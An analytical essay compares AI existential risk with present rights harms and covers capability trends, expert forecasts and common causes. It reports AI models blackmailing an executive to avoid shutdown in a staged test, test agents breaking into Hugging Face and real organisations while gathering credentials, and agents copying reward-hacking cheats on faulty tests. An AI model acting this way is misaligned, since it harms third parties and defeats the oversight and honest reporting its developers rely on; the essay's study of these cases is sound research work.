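### How fast AI is catching up

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a large set of mostly software tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 public models had horizons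 of up to 27 hours, and the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, as *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) also reported. If that pace continued for another year, the horizon would grow tenfold, to nearly seven working weeks.

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. This changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Each doubling may also not be an equal step in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute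 to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Forecasters have tended to guess too low. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months a new model had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts already felt "much too conservative". November's estimate of 27 hours is close to her original forecast, but METR measured it on a harder set of tasks, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

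Progress is also uneven. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the new AI tests that models designed useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the speed-up concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can therefore train models by trial and error. Poor judgement would handicap a system trying to run a country or outwit a government, but it matters less in hacking, where the attacker usually finds out at once whether a break-in has worked.

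### Blackmail in a staged test

The best-known evidence that AI might resist a shutdown comes from an experiment that Anthropic published in June 2025. Its researchers had 16 models from several companies handle email at a fictional firm. In the main scenario, the model read that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose him in 96 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80 percent and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. Telling the models not to do this reduced the blackmail but did not end it.

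The researchers designed the scenario so that blackmail was almost the only way for the model to save itself, and they made the means easy to find. A high rate of blackmail under those conditions doesn't show how often a model would do it in an ordinary office. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such case in real use. The models had also learned from human writing, including stories about machines that fight to survive, and may have been continuing what looked like one of those stories.

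That explanation is less reassuring given that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation seemed real, but in under 7 percent of those in which it wrote that it was probably in a test. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test will look safer in the laboratory than it is. When Türk warned about systems that blackmail their developers, he was describing behavior that researchers had produced on purpose. The experiment shows that models can reason their way to blackmail, which is one part of the argument, but not that they will do so unprompted.

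### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. It had relaxed the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking, and it believed it had isolated the test from the internet. But the agents (models that act on their own over many steps) reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. About 1,200 agents took part between 7 and 13 July, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI had intended them to work separately, but they shared discoveries, divided up the work and began to describe themselves as a "swarm".

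OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the clearest account of the agents' behaviour and quotes their written reasoning. One agent paused after noting that the attack would be unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent posted the word "GO", which it took as permission. Others refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the intruders had reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets.

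This is much better evidence for misaligned goals than the blackmail test, because nobody had written a scenario that led the agents to Hugging Face. The incident began in a test, but the victim was a real company. Most of the agents had already got the correct answer by cheating, but they carried on for days because they believed the grader would also check how they had found it. The grader did not, so the break-in gained them nothing. Like the boat, the agents were pursuing a score, but they broke into another company to get it.

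The agents' behavior also provides some evidence for the premise about power. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began to collect credentials and access that might be useful to the group, which is instrumental convergence on a small scale. But OpenAI (2026) wrote that all the evidence pointed to models "hyperfocused" on the test, and the agents could have done this without a wish to survive or a long-term plan.

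Experts disagreed about whether to call the agents "rogue". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, told Stokel-Walker that the system did what it was asked and cheated. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the word fitted because the behaviour was so far from what OpenAI intended, though he did not think the model had developed malicious goals. The argument from misalignment does not require malice, so the incident would still support it even if Woodward is right.

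The incident does not show how the models on sale behave, because OpenAI had left off its usual instructions and controls to measure what the models could do at their most dangerous. It later found that those instructions and controls could cut the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

Anthropic also lost track of its agents. After reviewing its tests, it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations (Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*). *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (Horne, 2026) reported that one model uploaded malicious software that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic called this a failure of containment, because its models had reached the internet through an environment that people had failed to seal, while OpenAI's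 had broken out of theirs. In October Anthropic admitted to more incidents, some involving government websites, according to *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (Moon, 2026). It then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

### Whether people would notice

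OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents earlier. In late May, an internal team saw one agent using an improvised message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced a monitoring tool's alert to the board but decided the test could continue, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. In early July, the security team erased the board when it rebuilt the affected system after a failure, but it did not understand what the agents had been doing with the board. The agents had a new one by 8 July. OpenAI did not connect the agents to the Hugging Face break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

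OpenAI had a tool that scans models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the tool's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI now requires such monitoring for tests of its most capable models, and expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

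A wider set of cases supports the same conclusion. METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 25 cases combine overreach with deception, and in five the agent took steps that might have fooled a user who looked closely. No agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every case.

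So far, people have missed warnings mainly because they were not looking or did not understand what they saw, problems they can correct. It is uncertain whether they could still catch a much more capable system, because today's monitoring depends largely on models writing out their reasoning in readable words and not hiding it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents inside AI companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge. The finding came from a study of models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March, months before the Hugging Face break-in. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers doubt better security alone will prevent more incidents as agents improve.

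### Deliberate misuse

The second route is misuse, which doesn't require misaligned AI, because a system that does exactly what its user asks could help that user make a weapon. Engineered pathogens worry researchers most, because a disease can spread far beyond its point of release. Swoboda and colleagues say AI could add to the danger by helping experts design pathogens worse than natural ones and by giving expert knowledge to people who lack it. They cite researchers who showed in 2022 that a drug-discovery program could instead propose thousands of possible chemical weapons. But chemicals don't multiply as pathogens do, so that result is weak evidence of an extinction risk.

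A lack of knowledge has limited attackers before. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists in the 1990s, but it still failed to make an effective biological weapon. AI might supply some of the missing knowledge. In a 2025 test by the nonprofit SecureBio and others, OpenAI's o3 model correctly answered 44 percent of difficult questions about practical virology, while expert virologists averaged 22 percent on questions in their own specialities.

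The research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 beginners attempted laboratory tasks related to making a virus, some with AI models from mid-2025 and others with only the internet. About 5 percent of the AI group and 7 percent of the internet group completed the core sequence of tasks. The models therefore gave no clear advantage overall, although the AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual steps. The trial is the most direct evidence available on what beginners can do, but its models are now more than a year old, and it did not test how much AI helps trained biologists.

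Catastrophe through misuse requires fewer assumptions than catastrophe through misalignment. It does not require AI that outperforms people at everything, and one group with the will and the skill might be enough. But very few people want to kill everyone, and those who do would have to succeed while the rest of the world tried to stop them.

In 2025, Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, tried to refute the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They considered nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate heating of the planet. They found that a nuclear war would probably not kill everyone. A pathogen might kill nearly everyone, but something would then have to kill the isolated groups that remained. Mass production of extremely powerful greenhouse gases could, in principle, make the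 Earth uninhabitable.

Vermeer and his colleagues could neither show that AI would cause extinction nor rule it out. To cause it, an AI system would need to aim for extinction, control key physical systems, persuade or deceive people into helping, and keep itself running after people were gone. Most of this would take time and leave traces, so people could respond. Their study is a good reason to doubt stories of sudden extinction. It is less reassuring about disempowerment, because a system or a small group could control the world's armies and economies without killing everyone.

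### What experts estimate

The most frequently quoted figure, a 5 percent chance of extinction or something as bad, dates from late 2023, when Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. They received 2,778 replies, a response rate of about 15 percent, and asked only some of the respondents about extinction. One group estimated the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5 percent and their mean was 16 percent. Other participants estimated the probability of the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI, and their median answer was 10 percent.

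Those answers cannot both be right, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause the outcome. Many respondents had probably never worked out a number before the survey, and people with strong views may have been more likely to reply. The survey shows that many AI researchers took the danger seriously in 2023, but not how large the danger is or what researchers think after the events of 2026.

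A newer survey of 111 AI experts, published by Severin Field in 2025, helps explain why experts disagree. Of the respondents, 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, and those who knew least about such ideas tended to be the least worried. This might mean that studying the arguments persuades people, or that people who are already worried are more likely to study them. The sample is too small to represent the whole field.

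In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median "superforecaster", someone with a strong forecasting record, put it at 0.38 percent. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. But the superforecasters gave only a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. They underestimated the pace of progress, though they may still be right about extinction.

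The International AI Safety Report, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives no single probability. Its second edition, published in February 2026, concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, and noted that experts disagree widely about how likely this is. It also reported that models had become better at telling tests from real use, and that several companies had added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help beginners make biological weapons. The Hugging Face break-in five months later is consistent with the report, since the agents never came close to escaping human control for good, but it shows that the relevant abilities were improving quickly.

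Insiders have given blunter warnings. The employees who signed July's open letter, and Coxon when he resigned in September, based theirs partly on models that outsiders had not seen. Amodei has also called for companies to slow down, as Daily Sabah's *AI leaders call to slow development amid fears for humanity's future* (2026) reported. His call carries some weight because slowing down could cost his own company money, though it could also suit a company that is already ahead. Outsiders can only partly check what insiders know. METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

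### Human frailty

Many critics argue that AI does serious harm only when people are careless, greedy, ignorant or malicious, and that takeover by a superintelligence is a distraction from those familiar failings. Whether it draws attention away from present harms is a separate dispute. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the critics' reasoning. AI can threaten humanity only through human frailty, so reducing that frailty would reduce the threat. Since we already have other reasons to reduce it, the critics conclude that there is little need to devote much effort to takeover scenarios.

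Swoboda and colleagues reply that the conclusion does not follow, because people can work on both. They add that if "frailty" means specific failings such as carelessness, some dangers may arise without it, for example when several research groups each act reasonably but their combined results are dangerous. If the word instead covers every human decision that leads to harm, they argue, the claim is true of any technology and does not help anyone decide what to do.

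The critics are right that much of the fault in the Hugging Face incident lay in ordinary human failings, but wrong that this makes research into loss of control unnecessary. OpenAI's staff missed warnings, left monitoring off and trusted a barrier that did not hold. To correct these failings, the company had to study how agents recruit one another and why they persist at impossible tasks, which it could not have learned from general advice to be careful.

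### Checkpoints

Other critics accept that a superintelligence could have dangerous goals but think people would have many opportunities to stop it. People could decline to build it or refuse to give it weapons, and it would depend on them for electricity and chips until the whole economy ran without people. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice the danger and turn the computers off. He has since called AI an existential risk, mainly because of misuse.

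Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints would fail, since a superintelligence could make money, hack into systems it had not been given, copy itself and prepare for attempts to shut it down. This reply assumes a great deal, because a system defined as better than people at everything would outwit them almost by definition, and that does not show whether anyone can build one. Swoboda and colleagues put more hope in the decision not to build it, but point out that developers may not recognise a dangerous system in advance and that competition discourages them from stopping. No leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, proposed in 2023.

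Events in 2026 weakened the confident version of Schmidt's question. Agents far less capable than a superintelligence operated for weeks before their developer, OpenAI, understood what they were doing. OpenAI then stopped them by ending the test, deactivating the main model and restricting access to it. The checkpoint of not building also looks a little better than it did in 2023. OpenAI paused part of its training after the break-in, and in late August its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold, by its own account at significant cost. One company's temporary pause is far from an agreement among competitors, but it shows that a developer can stop when it is frightened enough. Machines still depend on people for power, chips and repairs, which remains as strong an objection to an imminent takeover as before.

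### AI as a normal technology

In their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet. They argued that society would have time to adapt, because turning a new method into useful products takes much longer than inventing it, and organisations then need years or decades to change how they work. They also distinguished intelligence from power, arguing that a very intelligent system can do little harm if nobody gives it the means. They thought people could control AI with familiar methods, such as audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and strict limits on what each system may access. Companies, they argued, have a commercial reason to use these methods, since customers will not pay for machines they cannot trust.

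Narayanan and Kapoor thought the evidence for catastrophic misalignment too speculative to justify drastic measures, though they did not claim that catastrophe was impossible. They preferred policies that would make society more resilient whatever happened. In November 2025 they published a joint statement with the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario has superintelligence arriving within a few years. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until a much stronger form of general intelligence appeared, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived and spread soon. This narrowed their dispute to whether and when that will happen.

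The break-ins support much of what Narayanan and Kapoor wrote about methods of control. Ordinary monitoring would have caught the agents, and better isolation might have contained them. But the break-ins are harder to reconcile with the expectation that companies will adopt such methods in time, since one of the world's leading developers had the monitoring and did not switch it on. The slow spread of AI through the economy is also less reassuring when the danger arises inside a laboratory, before any customer has the product. Models' weak performance on tasks that require judgement still supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view, and Kapoor told reporters in November that it did not surprise him.

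### Doubts about an intelligence explosion

Many accounts of a takeover rely on an idea that the mathematician I. J. Good published in 1965. A machine better than people at designing machines could design a better one, which could do the same, and machines would soon be far more intelligent than people. If this happened within weeks, nobody would have time to correct a mistake.

Whether AI research would keep accelerating depends on how quickly the work gets harder. Suppose that AI takes a year to double the speed of AI research, and that each further doubling needs one and a half times as much work as the last. The second doubling would then take nine months and the third less than seven, and the infinite series of doublings would take four years in total. If each doubling needs three times as much work as the last, the second would take 18 months and the third 27, so the acceleration would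 slow down. Nobody has measured this ratio well enough to know which case applies. Newsroom America reported that METR's study of Anthropic found AI might be speeding up the company's progress by a factor of two, but a single doubling isn't enough to tell whether the next will take more or less time.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, gives another reason for doubt: experiments take time, however intelligent the experimenter. In his model, a researcher identifies a useful experiment with probability *b*, which represents intelligence, and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction *r* of the possible experiments are useful, the chance of picking a useful one is *b* + (1 − *b*)*r*. If one in ten is useful, an ordinary researcher with *b* = 0.1 succeeds 19 percent of the time, and a superintelligence with *b* = 0.9 succeeds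 91 percent of the time. If each experiment takes a year, the ordinary researcher needs about five years and three months on average, and the superintelligence about one year and one month. The superintelligence is almost five times as fast, but it still needs at least a year.

Luuk's model assumes that intelligence only improves the choice of experiment. A cleverer researcher might also design quicker experiments, run many at once or replace some with simulations, all of which would raise the limit. His argument is still strong against scenarios in which a machine invents a new weapon over a weekend, since living cells and factories would not work any faster. Luuk accepts that the argument is much weaker where experiments run on computers, and much of AI research is digital, as is hacking. In his simulations, a perfect chooser (*b* = 1) needed about 900 units of time to finish in the physical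 world and about 9 in the digital one.

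## Do the two dangers have the same causes?

Research on AI's present harms and research on AI takeover developed in largely separate communities. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called this separation a mistake. They argued that today's research directions, policies and collaborations could shape what happens much later, and that people working on immediate problems such as privacy and bias could use the other group's forecasts. This argument connects the two dangers but doesn't show that they have the same causes. For example, a government might create an inspectorate for biased hiring software and later have it inspect far more capable models, even if bias and takeover had nothing else in common.

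Brauner and Chan helped write a one-sentence public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. When critics called it a distraction, Brauner and Chan replied in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) that the present and future problems "share a common core". They argued that developers do not know how to build systems that reliably behave as intended, and that competition and weak accountability push organisations to use those systems before checking them. In their view, these failings lead to discrimination or false accusations with today's AI, and could lead to extinction with AI that outperforms people at planning and persuasion.

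Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, found that people on both sides want to address these root causes. They also think the picture of two sides is a caricature. People disagree about whether AI will soon do most paid work, whether the power of AI companies is undemocratic and whether openly released models are dangerous, and their answers do not sort neatly into two sets. In *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), for example, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously but rejects human-level general AI as the sole focus of debate. Bristow and colleagues think one of the deepest real differences is over how likely anyone is to build AI agents that people cannot control. Someone who thinks the chance is negligible can accept all the root causes and still see a danger only to human rights.

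One way to test whether the two dangers share a cause is to imagine removing that cause while everything else stays the same, and ask how much each danger would fall. This test is stricter than listing shared causes, because any two problems with the same technology will have something in common.

### Competitive haste

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI over his suicide, alleging that the company had squeezed months of safety testing of GPT-4o into a week to launch ahead of Google. If that is true, a race between companies endangered a child's life. Brauner and Chan give the milder example of Microsoft, which rushed out a Bing chatbot that threatened and insulted its users.

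They also mention the Dutch tax authority here, because it automated its checks to be more efficient. But a tax authority has no competitors, and neither the Australian officials who ran Robodebt nor the police in Xinjiang had to beat a rival to market. Without commercial haste, there would probably be fewer dangerous chatbots and image generators, but most of the harm governments have done would remain.

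Haste matters more to existential risk. A company that doubts the safety of its next model may still build it because it expects that a less careful rival would otherwise build one first. Governments reason the same way. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) noted that any move to slow American companies risks giving China an advantage. Every competitor might prefer that all of them slow down, yet still refuse to do so alone.

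Ending the race would give researchers more time to work out how to control a very capable system. The risk would fall a great deal if they succeeded, but if they never did, ending the race would mostly postpone the danger.

### Concentrated power

The two dangers are most closely linked when AI gives power to people whom nobody can stop. Police in Xinjiang could send thousands of people to camps based on a computer's list because no court or opposition party could stop them. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a much larger version of this, in which a dangerous group uses AI to gain and keep unprecedented power over everyone else. If nobody could ever remove that group, Ord would call the result an existential catastrophe. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues more generally that many of the catastrophes safety researchers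 fear, such as permanent political disempowerment, are "scaled up" versions of risks that researchers on social harms already study.

However, "concentrated power" can mean two things. The "handful of men" in Türk's speech have power over how AI develops. The officials who ruined Dutch families had power over benefits, and would have had it even if many small firms had competed to sell them software. Breaking up the largest AI companies would therefore do little to restrain a police state.

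Spreading power more widely might not prevent a loss of control, because a small laboratory can make the same mistake as a large one. Suppose that each developer of very capable AI has an independent 1 percent chance of losing control of it. The chance that at least one does so is about 5 percent with five developers and about 39 percent with fifty. Spreading power would therefore make a lasting tyranny less likely but could make an accident more likely.

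### Opaque systems

Dutch parents could not find out why the tax authority had picked them, so they could not challenge the reason. Similarly, AI developers cannot yet reliably read a model's goals from the billions of numbers inside it, so they could release one that behaves well only when it seems to be in a test.

Researchers on the two dangers write about some of the same problems but rarely work together. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 3,555 papers on AI ethics and AI safety. It found that the two fields overlapped on transparency, the reproducibility of results and weak governance, but that 95.4 percent of the papers did not engage with the other field. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) likewise found that 83 percent of collaborations stayed within one field, although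 Roytburg and Miller think that "transparency" in ethics and "interpretability" in safety both deal with opaque models.

But a shared topic is weak evidence of a shared cause, and here one word covers both secrecy and ignorance. Robodebt's formula was simple, but the people who received the bills could not see the error in it because the government did not show them how it had calculated their debts. A duty to disclose would have helped them, but it would not reveal a frontier model's goals, because the developer does not know them either. A breakthrough in reading models' goals would not help a benefit claimant who is refused access to their file.

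Secrecy contributes to both dangers when a company hides what it knows. If it does not disclose a failed test, the people its product may injure cannot act on the result, and neither can the officials who might stop a dangerous training run.

### Costs that fall on outsiders

The Australian government spent very little to send out a false debt notice, but the person who received it had to disprove the debt or pay it. Economists call a cost that falls on somebody other than the decision-maker an externality. In *Pitting Existential Risks Against Near-Term AI Risks is a False Dichotomy*, Ashby sees a similar pattern, comparing AI with nuclear weapons because a few people's decisions could affect the entire world.

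Suppose releasing a model would earn a company $10 billion but carry a one-in-1,000 chance of a catastrophe that does $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, ten times the profit, so the release would be bad for the world as a whole on average. But if the company is worth $500 billion, its shareholders can lose at most that amount. Their expected loss is only $500 million, far less than the profit, so they have a financial reason to favor the release.

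This reasoning works less well for extinction, which would kill the shareholders too. An executive who expected it would have strong selfish reasons to stop. Those who carry on mostly think that the risk is small, that they can manage it or that somebody else would take it anyway, and making them pay for more of the harm would change only some of those beliefs. A court can order a government to refund false debts, but nobody could collect damages after an extinction, so companies would have to pay in advance.

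### When the measure is not the aim

Many American hospitals run programs that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and easier access to appointments. Places are scarce, so hospitals use software to help choose who gets one. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used tools. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored about 200 million people a year at the time. The tool in the study did not take race into account. It predicted the cost of each patient's care over the following year, on the assumption that expensive patients are the sickest.

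The predictions of cost were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so they had to be sicker to get the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, discrimination and distrust of doctors had kept some of them from getting care. At the score that automatically put patients forward for the program, Black patients had 26.3 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients (4.8 against 3.8). Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients above that score from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

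Predicting cost more accurately would not have solved this. Suppose cost rises in proportion to illness, but one group receives only 80 cents' worth of care for every dollar's worth it needs. Its members must then be 25 percent sicker than everyone else to reach the same cost (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25). An algorithm that predicted cost perfectly would reproduce that gap.

The patients all came from one academic hospital, but the manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million people nationwide and found the same bias. When the researchers changed the target from cost to a combination of cost and health, the excess illness among Black patients with a given score fell by 84 percent.

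According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers tend to blame a failure on a wrongly specified objective, while ethics researchers blame social systems whose inequalities the software copies. Both explanations were right in the hospital case, because the makers had chosen the wrong target, and it was wrong because Black patients had received less care.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied what happens when AI agents can exploit a bad measure themselves. The 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents, used programming problems in which one test accepted only a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that recognises the test and returns the answer needed to pass. Agents that could not do the task honestly were supposed to stop and explain why. Only 7 percent of agents working alone cheated.

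Vaid then let agents see their teammates' work. After seeing a cheat that the automatic check had accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of agents that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheats only partly prevented cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. The behaviour also carried over to a second problem in the same conversation, on which 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32 percent of those that had not.

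One explanation is that agents treat cheating as allowed if the system accepts the result. Among 68 agents that worked alone and saw no cheat, 30 cheated after reading that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests. Among 68 agents that worked in teams and did not read that sentence, 4 cheated. Another explanation is that a teammate's cheat simply shows an agent how to pass, which would explain why agents copied rejected cheats.

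OpenAI's agents had used a message board to share ways to cheat before they broke into Hugging Face. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* suggests that the bad behaviour spread through the board, but adds that agents probably found the board only if they were already exploring how to cheat, so it is hard to know how much it changed them. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem because Vaid chose which agents would see a cheat.

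The experiments were limited to programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Cheating did not always persist. In the experiment with networks of 256 agents, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see a teammate's accepted cheat.

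The hospital algorithm and the coding agents first went wrong in the same way. People wanted healthier patients or working code, used cost or a passed test as a stand-in, and got the stand-in without the result they wanted. But the hospital algorithm only made forecasts, so its bias could be no larger than the gap between cost and need already in the records. An agent can look for new gaps, and a more capable agent will probably find more of them. The agents also broke a correct rule they had been given, whereas the hospital algorithm had been given no rule about need.

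The two cases therefore share a mechanism in the choice of a proxy measure, but beyond that they are only analogous. The difference affects what a fix can achieve. A better target removed most of the hospital algorithm's bias. Better tests would remove this particular opportunity for coding agents to exploit flaws, but Claude Opus 5.5 did not exploit the same faulty tests, so a model's training matters as well as the measure. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) warns that safety techniques that work on present systems but fail on more powerful ones could create a false sense of security.

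### The obedient machine

All five causes look more alike in general terms than in particular cases. Robodebt did enormous harm with a very weak system. The Dutch fraud software, however badly officials used it, could never have become a rival to the Dutch government. The platform in Xinjiang did what the police wanted. Loss of control would require a system that acts against its builders' wishes and is powerful enough to overcome people's attempts to stop it. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, distinguishes the two fields in much the same way, with AI safety mainly about systems that could rival humanity for control and AI ethics mostly about present-day technology.

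If an AI always did exactly what its owner wanted, its owner could never lose control of it. But the police in Xinjiang would still have their list, and would probably get it faster. Obedient AI could even remove a protection that people have now, because rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. Obedient machines would have stormed the Russian parliament during the Moscow coup of August 1991, but officers of an elite KGB unit refused to, and the coup collapsed.

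This is a serious objection to the common-cause claim, but it divides harms by whether somebody intends them, not by whether they threaten rights or survival. Accidental discrimination and loss of control are both unintended, while mass surveillance and permanent tyranny are both intended. An obedient AI would prevent some rights harms. The makers of the hospital algorithm presumably did not want to pass over sick Black patients, and software that followed their real wishes would not have done so. But an obedient AI would also make one existential catastrophe more likely, a tyranny that nobody can overthrow.

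Blaming profit for harms on both sides of that line gives little idea of what to change, because profit is missing as a cause from many of the worst cases and present in some of the best ones. Roytburg and Miller argue that markets favour capability over restraint because profits depend more on capability. That may well be true of AI companies, but the tax authority and the police were not selling anything, and companies also hope to profit from software that finds breast cancer.

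### Removing one cause at a time

Nobody can measure how far each danger would fall if a single cause disappeared, so the ratings below are rough judgements. The ratings for existential risk are less certain than those for rights harms because they rest on scenarios rather than known cases. The effects of removing each cause would not add up to 100 percent, because a disaster may need several causes at once. For example, if a company skips a test in haste and opacity hides the fault that the test would have found, removing either the haste or the opacity would prevent the disaster.

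| Cause removed | Fall in rights harms | Fall in existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive haste | Small: fewer unsafe consumer products, but little change in welfare or policing | Large if researchers can use the extra time to solve the control problem; otherwise mostly a delay |
| Concentrated power | Large where states abuse people deliberately; small where the harm is accidental | Large for permanent tyranny; none for loss of control, which might become more likely |
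| Opaque systems | Moderate: victims could challenge decisions, but open repression would continue | Moderate to large, if people could read a model's goals and acted on what they found |
| Costs that fall on outsiders | Large: careless accusations would become expensive for those who make them | Moderate: people who think the risk is tiny would still take it |
| Proxy objectives | Moderate: less accidental discrimination, but no change where the harm is intended | Large for loss of control; none for deliberate misuse |

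Every cause contributes to both dangers, so the common-cause claim is partly true. But only opacity and harms that fall on outsiders have at least a moderate effect on both, and opacity qualifies only because the word covers two problems that need different solutions. The entries in the right-hand column also depend on which catastrophe one fears. Someone who thinks loss of control is impossible would remove proxy objectives from that column and see concentrated power as the main link between AI's present abuses and any threat to humanity's future.

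## Could rights harms build up into an existential catastrophe?

Rights harms could lead to an existential catastrophe even if the two dangers had no common cause. Surveillance, disinformation and lost jobs might weaken a society so much that a shock it would once have survived destroys it. Preventing those harms would then also reduce existential risk, whether or not anyone builds a superintelligence.

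### Decisive and accumulative pathways

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two pathways to existential catastrophe. In the decisive one, an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, ends humanity or permanently cripples it. In the accumulative one, many smaller harms from AI weaken economies, governments and people's trust in one another until a triggering event causes a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each greenhouse gas emission does very little by itself.

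The accumulative pathway can also end abruptly, but a healthy society would have survived the final event. A long power cut, for example, is a catastrophe only for a country that can no longer cope with one, whereas a superintelligence might overthrow a well-run country as easily as a failing one.

If the accumulative hypothesis is right, some of the ethical concerns raised by the AI researcher Timnit Gebru might be existential. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told CNN in 2023 that her concerns were not "existentially serious" in the way his own were.

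### The world of 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a story set in 2040, when AI assistants and networked devices are part of almost everything people do. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made reasoned public debate nearly impossible. The assistants adjust their persuasion to each person's reactions, and people who have been misled once are easier to mislead again.

Security has also got worse. Criminals break into household devices, even mirrors and refrigerators, and join them into networks that attack power grids. Small private laboratories use AI to make deadlier pathogens. People can no longer be sure that a message from a friend is genuine.

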